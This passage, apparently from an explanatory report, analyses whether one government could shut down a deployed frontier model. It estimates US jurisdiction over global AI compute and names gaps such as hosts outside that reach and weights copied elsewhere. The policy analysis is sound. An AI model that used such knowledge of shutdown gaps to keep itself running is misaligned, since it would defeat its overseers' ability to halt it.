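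These figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing Washington could claim authority over, either because it is in the United States or because an American company operates it abroad:

54% + (48% × 46%) ≈ 76%

This fits Epoch AI's finding that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But the estimate mixes computing capacity with investment value. The project data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include unbuilt sites. The researchers also began by searching for "sovereign compute projects", so they may have missed many ordinary commercial data centers. Projects in China are probably underreported too.

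India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa have more than $10 billion in computing projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to control that capacity through an operator. Those machines would matter to the shutdown of a closed model only if its developer had put the weights there, but anyone could load an open-weight model onto them.

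### How far one government can reach

For a closed American model, these figures support the view that one government can do most of what a shutdown requires. The US government, which needed no other government's help in June, has authority over the developer, the companies that operate inference and most of the known hosts of Opus 5. It also has territorial authority over all six known large campuses.

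The opposing view is that the country where the servers are located ultimately decides whether they run. Its police can enter the building and its courts can give orders to the staff. This matters most if that country wants to keep a model running, because even one small site would prevent a complete halt, and its government could have the weights copied elsewhere.

A country acting alone has less power to stop a model. If Sweden closed the Stockholm region, Amazon could send most customers' requests to Ireland or Virginia, and only customers who had to keep their data in Sweden would lose access. A Swedish order would make sense if the danger came from those particular machines, for example because someone had tampered with the copy of the model there.

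Other governments could act together, but the United States would still matter more than all of them combined. If every other country with a copy of Opus 5 shut down its copy and the United States did not, Anthropic would keep all of the large campuses that researchers have located.
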